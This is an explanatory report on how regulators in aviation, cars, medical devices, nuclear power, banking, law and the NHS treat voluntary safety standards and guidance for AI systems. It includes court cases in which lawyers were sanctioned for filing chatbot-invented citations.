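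HSE sets a similar test when it asks for any alternative to be at least as effective as good practice. But the pipe firm can install its weld classifier and wait for an inspector to ask about it, whereas an aviation applicant has to persuade the regulator before using its system.

When a national aviation authority approves one applicant's alternative means of compliance, other applicants need their own approval to use the same method, according to EASA's *Can competent authorities approve alternative means of compliance (AltMOC)?* (2015). An approval may therefore give competitors an idea without allowing them to use it.

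An applicant can also depart from only part of the standard. The FAA's *AC 20-171* (2011), written for the previous edition of DO-178, allowed alternatives to all or part of it. Partial replacement is probably the practical route for AI, because most of the software around a trained model is ordinary code.

### Why DO-178C fits a trained model badly

DO-178C sorts software into five levels according to the worst effect of a failure, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). Level A has 71 objectives and level D has 26. At the higher levels, engineers break each requirement down until it is detailed enough to code, then trace it to the lines that implement it. They also trace each line back to a requirement, since a line that serves none might do something nobody intended. Then they measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code their tests exercise.

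Engineers can require a neural network that finds runways in camera images to detect a runway from three miles away in daylight, but nobody can identify the numbers inside the network that make it do so. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) also points out that every neuron in a network does some work on every input, so a single test can achieve 100% test coverage. Full coverage from one photograph would not show engineers how the network performs in fog.

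Once developers fix a neural network's weights, it will normally give the same answer to the same photograph every time, and Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that such outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) puts much of the blame on unpredictability, arguing that a network does not reliably give the same output for the same input, which is misleading for the systems regulators are now considering. A European study quoted in the 2026 paper offers a better diagnosis, describing the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". Engineers can repeat a test without difficulty, but they learn very little from it about the photographs they haven't tried.

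Industry reached a similar view. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed the existing standards for aircraft systems and, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, concluded that traditional methods could not provide enough confidence on their own.

### The neural network that the FAA accepted

The best documented departure is a modest tool, built by the American avionics company Collins Aerospace, that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It used a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computing power. Collins sent the FAA a paper describing the network, its operating conditions, its training data and process, and its test results. The two then agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an issue paper, a document that settles a novel question for a particular project.

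Bezzecchi and colleagues call the project a "valuable pathfinder" and say the network had to meet the normal level of assurance. (Cofer works for Collins.) The case shows that the FAA will accept a neural network on evidence that DO-178C doesn't describe, but two features make it a weak precedent for anything more dangerous.

The tool was at level D because it only gives advice, which the pilot can ignore. At that level, DO-178C does not require structural coverage, and the FAA does not count the source code as part of the approved design. Collins therefore avoided much of the conflict between the standard and the technology. It could presumably also test the network unusually well, since the older algorithm could supply the right answer for any flight.

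Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* quotes an industry speaker who doubts that AI needs a new kind of assurance, because engineers verify a feature by its behaviour, not by how it was built. This argument is persuasive for the altitude tool but less so for runway detection, where no formula can give the correct answer for every combination of glare, snow and faded paint, and engineers have to decide which images to test.

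### Europe's proposals and the joint standard

EASA chose to write general guidance before approving many systems, while the FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only applications that keep AI out of items at levels A and B and use only models trained offline on labelled examples. Until final rules exist, EASA sets terms for individual applicants through special conditions and similar documents.

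On 10 November 2025 EASA published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). It responds to the EU AI Act, which applies to most of aviation indirectly, through aviation law. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article that quotes the agency, the proposal limits how critical an AI system may be and rules out models that keep learning in service. The comment period closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published its responses, and that a second proposal would apply the framework to particular parts of aviation.

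A separate concept paper, which EASA released in draft on 3 June 2026, extends further, to reinforcement learning (where a model learns by trial and error), symbolic AI and systems that may operate with little or no human intervention. An applicant can use the paper to guess what the agency will ask for, but it doesn't have the legal effect of an acceptable means of compliance.

The joint standard from EUROCAE and SAE, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America, is the document most likely to become an accepted means of showing that AI in aircraft meets safety regulations. Instead of tracing each requirement to code, developers trace it through the data used to train and test the model. They define where the system will operate, for example at European airports in daylight, and collect images that represent those conditions. They keep the test images separate from the training images,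 and record which data and settings produced each version of the model. After measuring the model's performance on the test images, they check that it behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer as it did on the much larger one used to train it.

The standard is late. In August 2025 the committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), gave a target of June 2026 and mentioned about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting information to follow in mid-2027. The first edition covers only level C and below, so a company that wants a neural network to perform a level A function will have no agreed standard to follow or to measure an alternative against.

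Even after the standard is published, each authority will have to recognise it. The FAA objects that the standard concentrates on how developers build a model and gives too little guidance on evaluating the finished product. The agency wants evidence about the deployed model, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and how completely the data cover the intended conditions. The objection is reasonable, because a company can curate its data carefully and still produce a poor model. But an evaluation depends on the quality of the test images, which a regulator can't judge without knowing where they came from, so it will probably need evidence about both the development process and the finished model.

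Some AI systems in aviation need less work than this. EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A maintenance firm would have a good case for lighter requirements for its crack detector if engineers re-examined every part, but not if they saw only the parts the detector flagged. EASA also warned that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

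An applicant who fails to persuade the authority gets no approval. Delay alone can be expensive. *USA wollen neue Verkehrsflugzeuge schneller zertifizieren*, a German news report, describes the FAA holding back Boeing's 737 Max 10 over a software problem while the US transport secretary was promising faster certification. This example shows the regulator's power, but not how it treats departures from DO-178C. Regulators can also withdraw permission. They grounded the 737 Max worldwide in 2019 after two crashes, and the FAA did not let it carry passengers again for 20 months.

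### Faults and limitations in cars

Car makers have three main standards to consider. ISO 26262 deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a short circuit or a programming error that disables the brakes. ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as designed but not well enough for the situation, such as the software in the Tempe crash, which made no allowance for pedestrians outside crosswalks. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should cover.

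ISO 26262 assigns each hazard an integrity level and provides tables of recommended methods for each level, so an engineer can look up what to do. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) explains why such tables are hard to write for AI. The methods in functional safety standards were chosen for ordinary software, and nobody stated how effective each one had to be. The standards' numerical targets apply only to random hardware faults, so a committee trying to choose equally effective methods for a neural network has no figure to match.

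The available figures are also discouraging. At the highest integrity level in IEC 61508, the parent standard for industry, a safety function may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of common image classifiers at between one in ten and one in a thousand. Their estimate is four years old, and the two figures measure different things. A car's camera records a pedestrian in many successive frames, and the car may have radar as well, so a mistake in one frame need not make the whole system fail. The developer still has to show that the mistakes don't all happen together, and a classifier may miss a child in a dark coat in every frame.

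Adler and Klaes recommend a safety case that explains why the chosen measures are enough for the particular system. UL 4600 takes that approach and doesn't prescribe a pass mark for road tests. This gives a developer more freedom than a table of methods would, but makes compliance harder for an outsider to check.

### Recalls in America and authorisation in Britain

The United States does not generally require cars to be approved before they are sold. Manufacturers must meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and certify their own compliance. None of those standards requires ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or UL 4600, so a company that follows none of the three does not have to justify that choice to the federal government before selling a car.

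After a car goes on sale, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety, even if the car meets every federal standard. A manufacturer that discovers such a defect must report it within five working days and remedy it free of charge. Evidence that the manufacturer followed ISO 21448 might help it argue that there is no defect, but the agency judges the car itself and its effect on road safety.

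In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars after NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent drivers from misusing it, a weakness that later came up in the *Benavides* trial. Tesla said it disagreed with the agency's analysis but issued a software update. Four months later NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update had worked. A software recall costs far less than replacing the brakes in two million cars, so the threat of another investigation may matter more to a company like Tesla than the recall itself.

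American states can be stricter. California requires permits for driverless cars, and in October 2023 it suspended Cruise's permits, three weeks after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. The state found the cars unsafe for public use and said Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Neither finding depended on a voluntary standard. Losing the permits cost Cruise far more than its $500,000 criminal fine, and General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

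Britain has chosen to authorise self-driving cars in advance. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. The government must judge safety by a statement of safety principles, which it has to write so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Unlike those principles, ISO 26262 has no legal force in the decision, because the Act does not mention it, but an applicant who had not followed it would be taking a risk.

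No amount of compliance with ISO 26262 can show that a car meets this test, because the standard sets no accident rate. Road trials can't easily show it either. Britain has roughly five road deaths for every billion vehicle miles. If a fleet drove *n* miles without a death, statisticians could be 95% confident that its true rate was below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below five per billion, the fleet would need

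n = 3 ÷ 0.000000005 = 600 million miles

without a single death, and the average driver is presumably less safe than a careful and competent one. Developers can use injuries and near misses, which are more common, but they then have to argue that these predict deaths. They will need simulations, engineering evidence and a safety case as well, and this is where the voluntary standards will matter.

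Once the system is running, the government can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and can fine the responsible company. Giving false safety information or withholding safety information can be a crime. The government sought evidence on the principles in 2025 and planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027, so there is no British decision on a departure from the principles.

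### Medical devices and the list of recognised standards

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must clear or approve most medical devices of moderate or high risk before they are sold. Almost every application for a device that uses software refers to two standards, ISO 14971 and IEC 62304. ISO 14971 covers risk management, in which the manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates and reduces the risks, weighs the remaining risks against the benefits, and monitors the device after sale. IEC 62304 covers software development and maintenance, and requires more detailed work when a failure could cause serious injury.

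Both are on the FDA's list of recognised consensus standards. A manufacturer can declare conformity with a recognised standard and then usually submit fewer supporting documents. Otherwise it has to supply other evidence, which for a device similar to one already on the market means evidence that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one. The FDA can also question a declaration, or decide that the standard doesn't address the risk at issue.

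Using the list carries a risk, because under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act a device that its maker represents as conforming to a recognised standard is "adulterated" unless it conforms in all respects. Falsifying a declaration of conformity is a separate offence. As with DO-178C, a company is safer if it openly departs from the standard than if it claims to follow it and doesn't.

Neither standard sets a required level of accuracy for an AI model. For a model that looks for wrist fractures in X-rays, ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to consider missed fractures, but leaves the manufacturer to set the acceptable level of risk. IEC 62304 calls for a detailed design of the software's parts, which is hard to provide for a neural network for the same reason that DO-178C is hard to apply to one. The application is likely to be decided by a clinical test on X-rays from several hospitals,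 including images from old machines and of patients who are difficult to X-ray.

Since 2022 American law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a plan for future updates when it applies for approval of a device. The maker of an AI system that detects fractures, for example, might plan to retrain it on new X-rays each year and release the new version only if it misses no more fractures than the current one. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a fresh application. A change that departs from the plan, such as releasing a version that fails the company's own test, may need a new application.

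### The American quality rule

ISO 13485 is the clearest case of a voluntary standard becoming compulsory. It sets requirements for a medical device maker's quality system in areas such as design, suppliers, complaints and corrections. Manufacturers selling in America used to follow the FDA's own quality regulation, and many also followed ISO 13485 because other countries expected it. The FDA has written the 2016 edition of the standard into its regulation, with some additions on matters such as records and labelling. The change took effect on 2 February 2026.

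Before that date, a manufacturer that failed an ISO audit might have lost its certificate. The same failing can now make its devices adulterated under federal law, which exposes the manufacturer to warning letters, seizures, court orders and refused approvals. The FDA doesn't require an ISO 13485 certificate, and holding one doesn't exempt a manufacturer from FDA inspection.

The rule also gives inspectors access to internal audits and management reviews, which the old regulation had largely kept from them. Some manufacturers objected that staff would write less candid audits if the FDA could read them. The worry is reasonable, but an inspector who can't see the audits has no good way to tell whether the company acts on them.

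ISO 14971 remains voluntary. ISO 13485 requires risk management and refers to ISO 14971 for guidance, so a manufacturer can still use another method. It should expect to explain that method at an inspection as well as in its application.

The FDA had already applied the old version of the rule to an AI company, Exer Labs, whose software used AI to analyse people's movement. In a warning letter in February 2025, the agency said the company was marketing the software for diagnosis and treatment without the necessary clearance. An inspection had also found that the company lacked adequate procedures for, among other things, correcting quality problems. As with HSE and missing risk assessments, the FDA didn't need to decide whether the model was accurate.

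### Assessment principles for nuclear plants

Operating a nuclear reactor in Britain requires a site licence, which carries 36 standard conditions. One requires adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases, and another requires the operator to control any modification to the plant. Breaking a condition is a criminal offence, but none of the conditions specifies which AI methods are acceptable.

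ONR's inspectors judge the operator's case using ONR's Safety Assessment Principles as guidance. The principles place no legal duty on the operator, but it will have to answer questions based on them. For safety systems that depend on software, the principles call for evidence that the developer followed appropriate standards throughout development, and for independent specialists to test and analyse the finished system. If there are weaknesses in the development, the operator needs to compensate with measures that address those particular weaknesses.

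A departure is therefore possible, but it can require a lot of extra testing. By the calculation used for road deaths, an operator would need about 3,000 realistic tests without a failure to show by testing alone that an AI shutdown system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 would take ten times as many. A single failure, or any change to the model, would cast doubt on whether those tests were enough. Most operators would do better to give the AI a less critical job and use a simpler system for the shutdown.

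Something similar happened with ordinary software. In 2009 the British, French and Finnish regulators jointly told the designers of the EPR, a French reactor, that its control and safety systems, which both relied heavily on computers, were too closely connected. For the version now under construction at Hinkley Point in Somerset, the designers added a backup safety system that doesn't use a computer. They had to change the plant because the regulators were unconvinced by the argument for relying on software, even though the regulators had not banned it.

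Sellafield Ltd, which runs a large nuclear site in north-west England, committed in its security plan to have authorised testers check its computer systems every year. The checks did not take place as planned, and in 2024 the company pleaded guilty to this and other cyber security offences and was fined £332,500. A firm outside the nuclear industry could have skipped the same tests without breaking any law, but Sellafield had put them in a plan that the regulator approved.

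Regulators are still working out what to require for AI. HSE has worked with ONR and the Environment Agency on a regulatory sandbox for AI in nuclear installations, where developers and regulators can discuss a proposed use before anyone applies for permission. An operator might learn early that its evidence is too weak, but the sandbox doesn't grant permission. In 2024 ONR and its American and Canadian counterparts also published joint principles advising developers to build on existing nuclear engineering practice and to limit the harm an AI failure could do.

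In 2021 ENIQ, a European network that specialises in inspecting nuclear plants, published a recommended practice for qualifying inspection systems that use machine learning. It suits the pipe firm unusually well. Although the practice is voluntary, if the firm wanted its classifier to examine reactor welds but hadn't followed it, the operator would probably want to know why.

### The sectors compared

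| Sector | What is mandatory | Status of the standards | What a company that departs must show | If the regulator is not persuaded | Documented case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Airworthiness rules and approval | DO-178C is an acceptable means of compliance; ED-324 is a draft | Compliance by another method, with equivalent software safety in Europe | No approval, or delay | FAA accepted Collins's altitude tool at level D |
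| Cars, United States | Federal vehicle standards; recall of unsafe defects | ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 are voluntary | Nothing before sale; afterwards, that there is no safety defect | Recall; loss of a state permit | Tesla recalled about two million cars in 2023, though not for departing from a standard |
| Self-driving cars, Britain | Authorisation, judged by the statement of safety principles | The same standards are likely to serve as evidence | Safety at least equal to careful and competent drivers | Refusal, suspension or withdrawal; fines | None yet |
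| Medical devices, United States | Clearance or approval for most riskier devices; ISO 13485 through the quality rule | ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 are recognised but voluntary | Other evidence of safety and effectiveness; no choice about ISO 13485 | Refusal, warning letter, seizure or court order | Exer Labs received a warning letter in 2025 under the old quality rule |
| Nuclear plants, Britain | Site licence and its conditions | Assessment principles guide inspectors | An adequate safety case, with measures to compensate for weaknesses | Refused permission, design changes or prosecution | EPR designers added a backup without a computer |

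## Banks, lawyers and clinicians who use AI

Banks, law firms and hospitals can adopt many AI tools without asking a regulator first. But banks must operate prudently, lawyers must not mislead the court, and doctors must give competent care. Regulators and courts can punish them for breaching these general duties, including by doing something that non-binding guidance on AI had warned against.

### American guidance on bank models

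Banks used statistical models to decide who gets a loan long before they used chatbots. For fifteen years the main American document on the risks of these models was SR 11-7, a 2011 letter from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It was only guidance, but large banks set up departments to apply it.

On 17 April 2026 those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with the Federal Reserve's shorter *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. Most of the advice is familiar. Banks should normally validate a model before first using it, compare its predictions with what happened, and learn how a vendor's model works before relying on it. They should also arrange "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the model's developers and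 senior enough to get the model changed.

The agencies aimed the new guidance mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets, and promised that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, however, they kept their power to act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk.

The guidance covers a neural network that scores loan applicants but not generative or agentic AI, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. Banks must work out their own controls for those systems, which they know least about and have the least guidance on. But the guidance defines a model as a method for producing quantitative estimates, and much of its advice would be hard to apply to a chatbot that summarises loan files. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day as the guidance, announces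 plans for a request for information on how banks use AI.

### The rule that guidance is not law

In September 2018 the American bank regulators said in a joint statement that they do not criticise banks for "violations" of guidance. That November two trade associations, the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, petitioned for a formal rule that would hold future officials to the statement. According to the ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Issue Final Rules Clarifying Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021), the regulators granted much of what the associations asked for. The Federal Reserve's version, *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021), bars examiners from criticising a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance and bars the Federal Reserve from taking enforcement action on that basis. Examiners may still cite guidance, even in writing, as an example of safe and sound conduct.

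One critic of the proposal thought this distinction would be difficult for "human beings to parse in practice". Suppose a bank has lent $2 billion relying on a model that nobody has tested. The examiner may not write that the bank failed to validate the model as SR 26-2 recommends, but may write that the bank could lose a lot of money because it doesn't know how often the model is wrong, and that SR 26-2 describes ways to find out. A compliance officer might read both statements as the same instruction. The second is fairer, though, because the examiner has to identify a danger, and the bank can respond by showing that it controls the danger in another way.

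One commenter asked for a safe harbour, so that examiners could not criticise a bank that had followed the examples in guidance. The Federal Reserve refused, because the examples are general and examiners must consider each bank's circumstances. Examiners can therefore still criticise a bank that closely follows the guidance on models.

### Unsafe or unsound practices

American regulators have been able to order banks to stop "unsafe or unsound" practices since 1966, but Congress never defined the phrase. Courts often followed John Horne, a regulator at the time, who described such practices as conduct that departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and could create abnormal risk. In 2020 the OCC fined Citibank $400 million over long-standing weaknesses in its risk management and data governance, without having to show that the bank had violated any guidance.

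The OCC and the FDIC have since narrowed the meaning of the phrase. Their rule *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), in force since 2 November, requires them to show actual or likely financial harm. The table gives the three levels of criticism examiners can now use.

| Finding | What examiners must show | Consequence for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe or unsound practice | Imprudent conduct that has materially harmed the bank's finances, or is likely to harm them or the deposit insurance fund | Possible formal order or fine |
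| Matter requiring attention | Imprudent conduct that has caused such harm or could reasonably be expected to, or a breach of banking law | The bank must correct the problem and tell its board |
| Supervisory observation | A lesser weakness | No required action |

Suppose the untested model predicts that 2% of the $2 billion in loans will default, and the true figure is 5%. If the bank recovers nothing from the defaulters, its unexpected loss is

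$2 billion × (0.05 − 0.02) = $60 million

For a bank with $4 billion of capital, $60 million is 1.5%. Nobody can say in advance whether that is material, because the agencies declined to set a figure. They will apply a lower threshold to large, complex banks than to small, simple ones.

It is harder for an examiner to show that a loss is likely when the bank has never measured the model's errors. Tests that find a fault give the examiner evidence, so a bank that tests nothing may escape a formal order until the loans go bad. The middle level of criticism partly solves this, because the examiner needs to show only that harm could reasonably be expected. The OCC and FDIC argue that this lower standard would have let examiners challenge Silicon Valley Bank in 2022 over its exposure to rising interest rates, before it failed.

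Examiners must also show that the bank departed from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. Commenters asked for a list of those standards, but the agencies left the matter to examiners' judgement, "based on objective facts and sound reasoning". The agencies agreed that prudence does not require best practice. Without a list, examiners will probably start with SR 26-2 to find out how prudent banks handle models.

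The new definition gives banks less relief than it appears to. The older, broader test still applies to individual directors and officers, according to the law firm Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). The Federal Reserve has adopted similar limits only through guidance, and state supervisors such as New York's have not changed their approach. Examiners can also consider an observation when they rate a bank's management, and a poor rating can restrict the parent company's activities.

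### Rule-making by the back door

An American agency normally has to publish a draft of a regulation and respond to comments before adopting it, but it can issue guidance without doing either. Critics object that if examiners then insist on the guidance, banks must follow a rule they weren't consulted about. Examinations are confidential, so outsiders can't see when this happens. The American Action Forum, a think tank that favours less regulation, writes that informal findings "often operate as de facto mandates". A supporter of the 2026 rule complained that regulators had moved decisions out of public rule-making and into private supervision, one bank at a time.

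Defenders of guidance reply that Congress itself prohibited unsafe and unsound practices. If regulators withdrew every guidance document, examiners would still enforce that prohibition, and banks would know less about what to expect. The Federal Reserve adds that Congress deliberately exempted policy statements from the consultation requirement. Opponents of the 2026 rule also pointed to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks' products changed faster than regulations could.

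The reply is convincing where a bank can persuade an examiner to accept another method, but less so where the bank gives in because the same examiner will be back next year. Banks seldom sue their supervisors. Requiring examiners to explain the danger in writing, with facts, gives the bank something to appeal against, so it probably does more to stop guidance from being enforced as law than declaring that guidance isn't law.

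### The Bank of England's expectations

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, is less shy about wanting banks to follow its guidance. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) sets out "expectations" for banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. As Di Francesco and colleagues summarise its five principles, a bank should:

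- keep an inventory of its models and classify their risks;
- make the board and senior managers accountable for them;
- meet high standards in developing, documenting and using them;
- have independent staff validate them;
- control the remaining risk, for instance by restricting how staff use a model.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (2026) clarified in an amendment that these expectations "are not conditions for internal model approval", so a bank that falls short does not automatically lose that approval. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard nevertheless describes SS1/23 as having "enforcement bite". The legal basis for enforcement is the PRA's binding Fundamental Rules, which require banks to act prudently and manage their risks effectively.

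Individuals can be liable too. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to oversee a supplier during a computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. The case did not involve AI, but a manager who bought a lending model without asking how the vendor had tested it could be accused of a similar failure.

The PRA also takes a different approach to new technology. It discussed its 2023 principles with 21 firms at roundtables on AI in October 2025. On 1 April 2026, the Bank of England and the PRA wrote to ministers about how their existing rules apply to AI. TLT's *The Bank of England and PRA set out plans* (2026) attributes the letter to Sarah Breeden and Sam Woods, two senior Bank officials. According to Financial Institutions News, the regulators explained that the 2023 principles do not depend on the technology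 and deliberately include factors relevant to AI. A British bank that uses a chatbot in lending decisions therefore can't rely on an exclusion like the American one.

### Invented cases in the English courts

English courts can discipline lawyers who appear before them without waiting for a professional regulator. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court dealt with two cases in which lawyers had relied on court decisions that did not exist.

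In the first, a homeless man wanted temporary accommodation from his council. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five invented cases and said the council had a duty to house him when it had only a power to do so. When the council's solicitor asked about the citations, the barrister drafted a reply calling the mistakes "cosmetic errors", and the law centre sent it. A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each towards the council's costs.

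The second was a claim for £89.4 million against a Qatari bank. The claimant's side cited 45 authorities, 18 of which did not exist, including a decision attributed to the judge who was reading the papers. The claimant had done the research with publicly available AI tools and other online sources, and his solicitor had not checked it.

| Person | Conduct | Response of the High Court |
|---|---|---|
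| Barrister in the housing case | Cited invented cases and gave no coherent explanation | Referral to the regulator; grounds for contempt proceedings, but none started |
| Supervising solicitor in the housing case | Reacted inadequately when the council reported the problem | Referral to the regulator |
| Paralegal in the housing case | Passed on the council's questions and followed instructions | No criticism |
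| Solicitor in the bank case | Relied on the client's research | Referral to the regulator |
| Barrister who advised in the bank case | Advised against the application but apparently did not point out the fakes | No referral |

The court gave several reasons for not starting contempt proceedings against the barrister, including her inexperience and doubts about her supervision. It warned that its decision was not a precedent. The most serious charge a lawyer can face for deliberately putting false material before a court is perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

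### The duty to the court and the guidance on AI

The binding rules that applied in *Ayinde* do not mention AI. Barristers must do competent work and must not knowingly or recklessly mislead the court. Solicitors have similar duties and remain accountable for work that others do for them. In January 2024 the Bar Council, which represents barristers, issued guidance that warned them not to trust a chatbot's output and said that misleading the court by accident would still be "incompetent and grossly negligent". The solicitors' regulator and the judiciary had published similar guidance.

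The High Court quoted this guidance at length but based the duty to check citations on lawyers' ordinary duties, and did not treat departing from the guidance as the offence. It compared relying on a chatbot with relying on a trainee or an internet search. The barrister in the housing case denied knowingly using AI, and neither the first judge nor the High Court established how she had found the cases. The court could still refer her, because lawyers may not cite invented cases, wherever they come from.

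The guidance mainly helped to show that the risk was well known, which made ignorance a poor excuse. It could matter more in a contempt case, which requires more than carelessness. The lawyer must have known that the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true. A lawyer who had read that chatbots invent cases, and then filed a chatbot's list of cases without opening any of them, would find it harder to claim an honest belief that they were real.

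The court found that publishing guidance "on its own is insufficient" to change behaviour, and told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures. In future hearings of this kind, judges can ask whether they have done so. A law firm with no system for checking research done with AI may therefore have to explain that in court, even if its partners broke no specific rule about AI.

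Following advice on AI is no defence for a lawyer who fails to check the output. A tax tribunal had suggested reducing the danger with better prompts, such as asking the tool not to answer when it is unsure. The High Court doubted that this would materially reduce the risk, and insisted on checking the output against an authoritative source.

### Disqualification in Alabama

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) first made American courts widely aware of the problem. A lawyer had cited cases that ChatGPT invented and, when the judge demanded copies, asked ChatGPT to summarize them. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

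Two years later, in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines were not deterring lawyers. Lawyers at Butler Snow, who were defending a former head of the state's prisons, had filed two motions with citations invented by ChatGPT. The judge publicly reprimanded three of them, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. They also had to give copies of the decision to their other clients and to the judges in their other cases, which may have harmed them more than a fine would have.

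The judge did not sanction the firm, Butler Snow. It had warned its lawyers about AI and required them to get approval before using it for legal research. The lawyer had used ChatGPT without approval. No law required the firm to have this policy, but it helped to protect the firm and was further evidence that the lawyer should have known better.

### Clinical safety standards in the NHS

Doctors in England are beginning to use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. Suppose a patient mentions she is allergic to penicillin and the scribe writes that she has no allergies. If the doctor signs the note without reading it, a colleague could later prescribe her penicillin.

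Two NHS standards cover hazards of this kind in health software generally, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy the software. Each calls for a clinical safety officer (a registered clinician with suitable training), a hazard log and a clinical safety case. The manufacturer of the scribe would record wrong allergies as a hazard. The hospital might then require doctors to read allergies back to the patient before signing.

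NHS bodies usually describe the two standards as mandatory, but the law may not require compliance with them. They are information standards under section 250 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012, which originally required NHS bodies, and private providers working for them, to "have regard" to such standards. Under that duty, a hospital must take a standard seriously and needs a good reason to depart from it, but it does not have to comply in every case. Parliament passed legislation for a duty to comply in 2022, and legislation to extend information standards to IT suppliers in 2025. Whether those stronger duties cover these two older standards depends on how the government brings the changes into force. A hospital should therefore check before telling a supplier that the law requires DCB0129, though it can always require the standard by contract.

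Hospitals also have a general duty to provide safe care. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and care in England, can enforce that duty. If a hospital had installed the scribe without a hazard log, and the patient was given penicillin, the regulator could, without first settling the status of DCB0160, ask how the hospital had assessed the risk.

### NHS England's position on AI scribes

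In guidance published in April 2025, NHS England said it expects organisations using AI scribes to follow both safety standards, assess the effect on patients' data and make sure clinicians review what the software writes. Products that summarise a consultation, rather than just transcribe it, are likely to count as medical devices and so need to meet the rules for those too. In June 2025 NHS England warned organisations against scribes that did not meet its requirements, because some staff were already using them.

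The guidance doesn't transfer responsibility to the software company. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, expects them to keep accurate records and holds them responsible for the decisions they make with AI. The doctor who signs a false allergy note without reading it is in much the same position as the solicitor who filed his client's citations. If the patient suffers serious harm, the hospital also has a statutory duty of candour, which requires it to tell her truthfully what it knows about the incident, and it would be unwise to leave out the AI scribe's role.

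However, a doctor who sees 30 patients a day and spends two minutes checking each note needs an hour a day to review them. If the hospital bought the AI scribe to save that hour and filled it with more appointments, the doctor becomes the liability sink that Ryan and colleagues describe, and the hospital should not count the review as a safeguard.

### Mock juries and missed scans

Radiologists worry instead that AI creates a record of what they missed. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues tested this in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025) with 1,334 American adults, who read about a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what the AI had found and what participants learned about its error rates. Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows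 the share who sided with the patient.

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34% | 56% |
| The AI flagged it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI flagged it, and half of its flags are false alarms | 49% | 73% |

When the radiologist ignored a correct AI warning, the share of people who sided against the radiologist was 17 percentage points higher for the brain bleed and 14 points higher for the cancer than when no AI was used. When the AI also missed the problem, the share was only six points and one point lower than with no AI. With about 130 people in each group, those two falls could easily be due to chance.

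In the brain bleed case, telling participants that half of the AI's flags are false alarms cut the share who sided against the radiologist from 73% to 49%. In the cancer case, the share fell by only six points, which again could be chance. A defence lawyer would still want the jury to hear the false alarm rate, so a hospital that never measured it may leave its radiologists without useful evidence.

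In a later experiment with just under 300 participants, members of the same group compared two ways of reading scans with AI. In both, the AI correctly flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist rejected the warning. About three-quarters of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result already available. About 53% did so when the radiologist had read the scan first without the AI's result and then again with it. Reading every scan twice takes more time, and the experiment did not test whether it catches more bleeds.

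These figures are a poor forecast of verdicts. The participants read a short description, heard no opposing experts and did not deliberate with other jurors. Many real claims settle, and judges rather than juries decide clinical negligence cases in England. The comparisons between groups are more useful than the percentages, because participants were assigned to groups at random.

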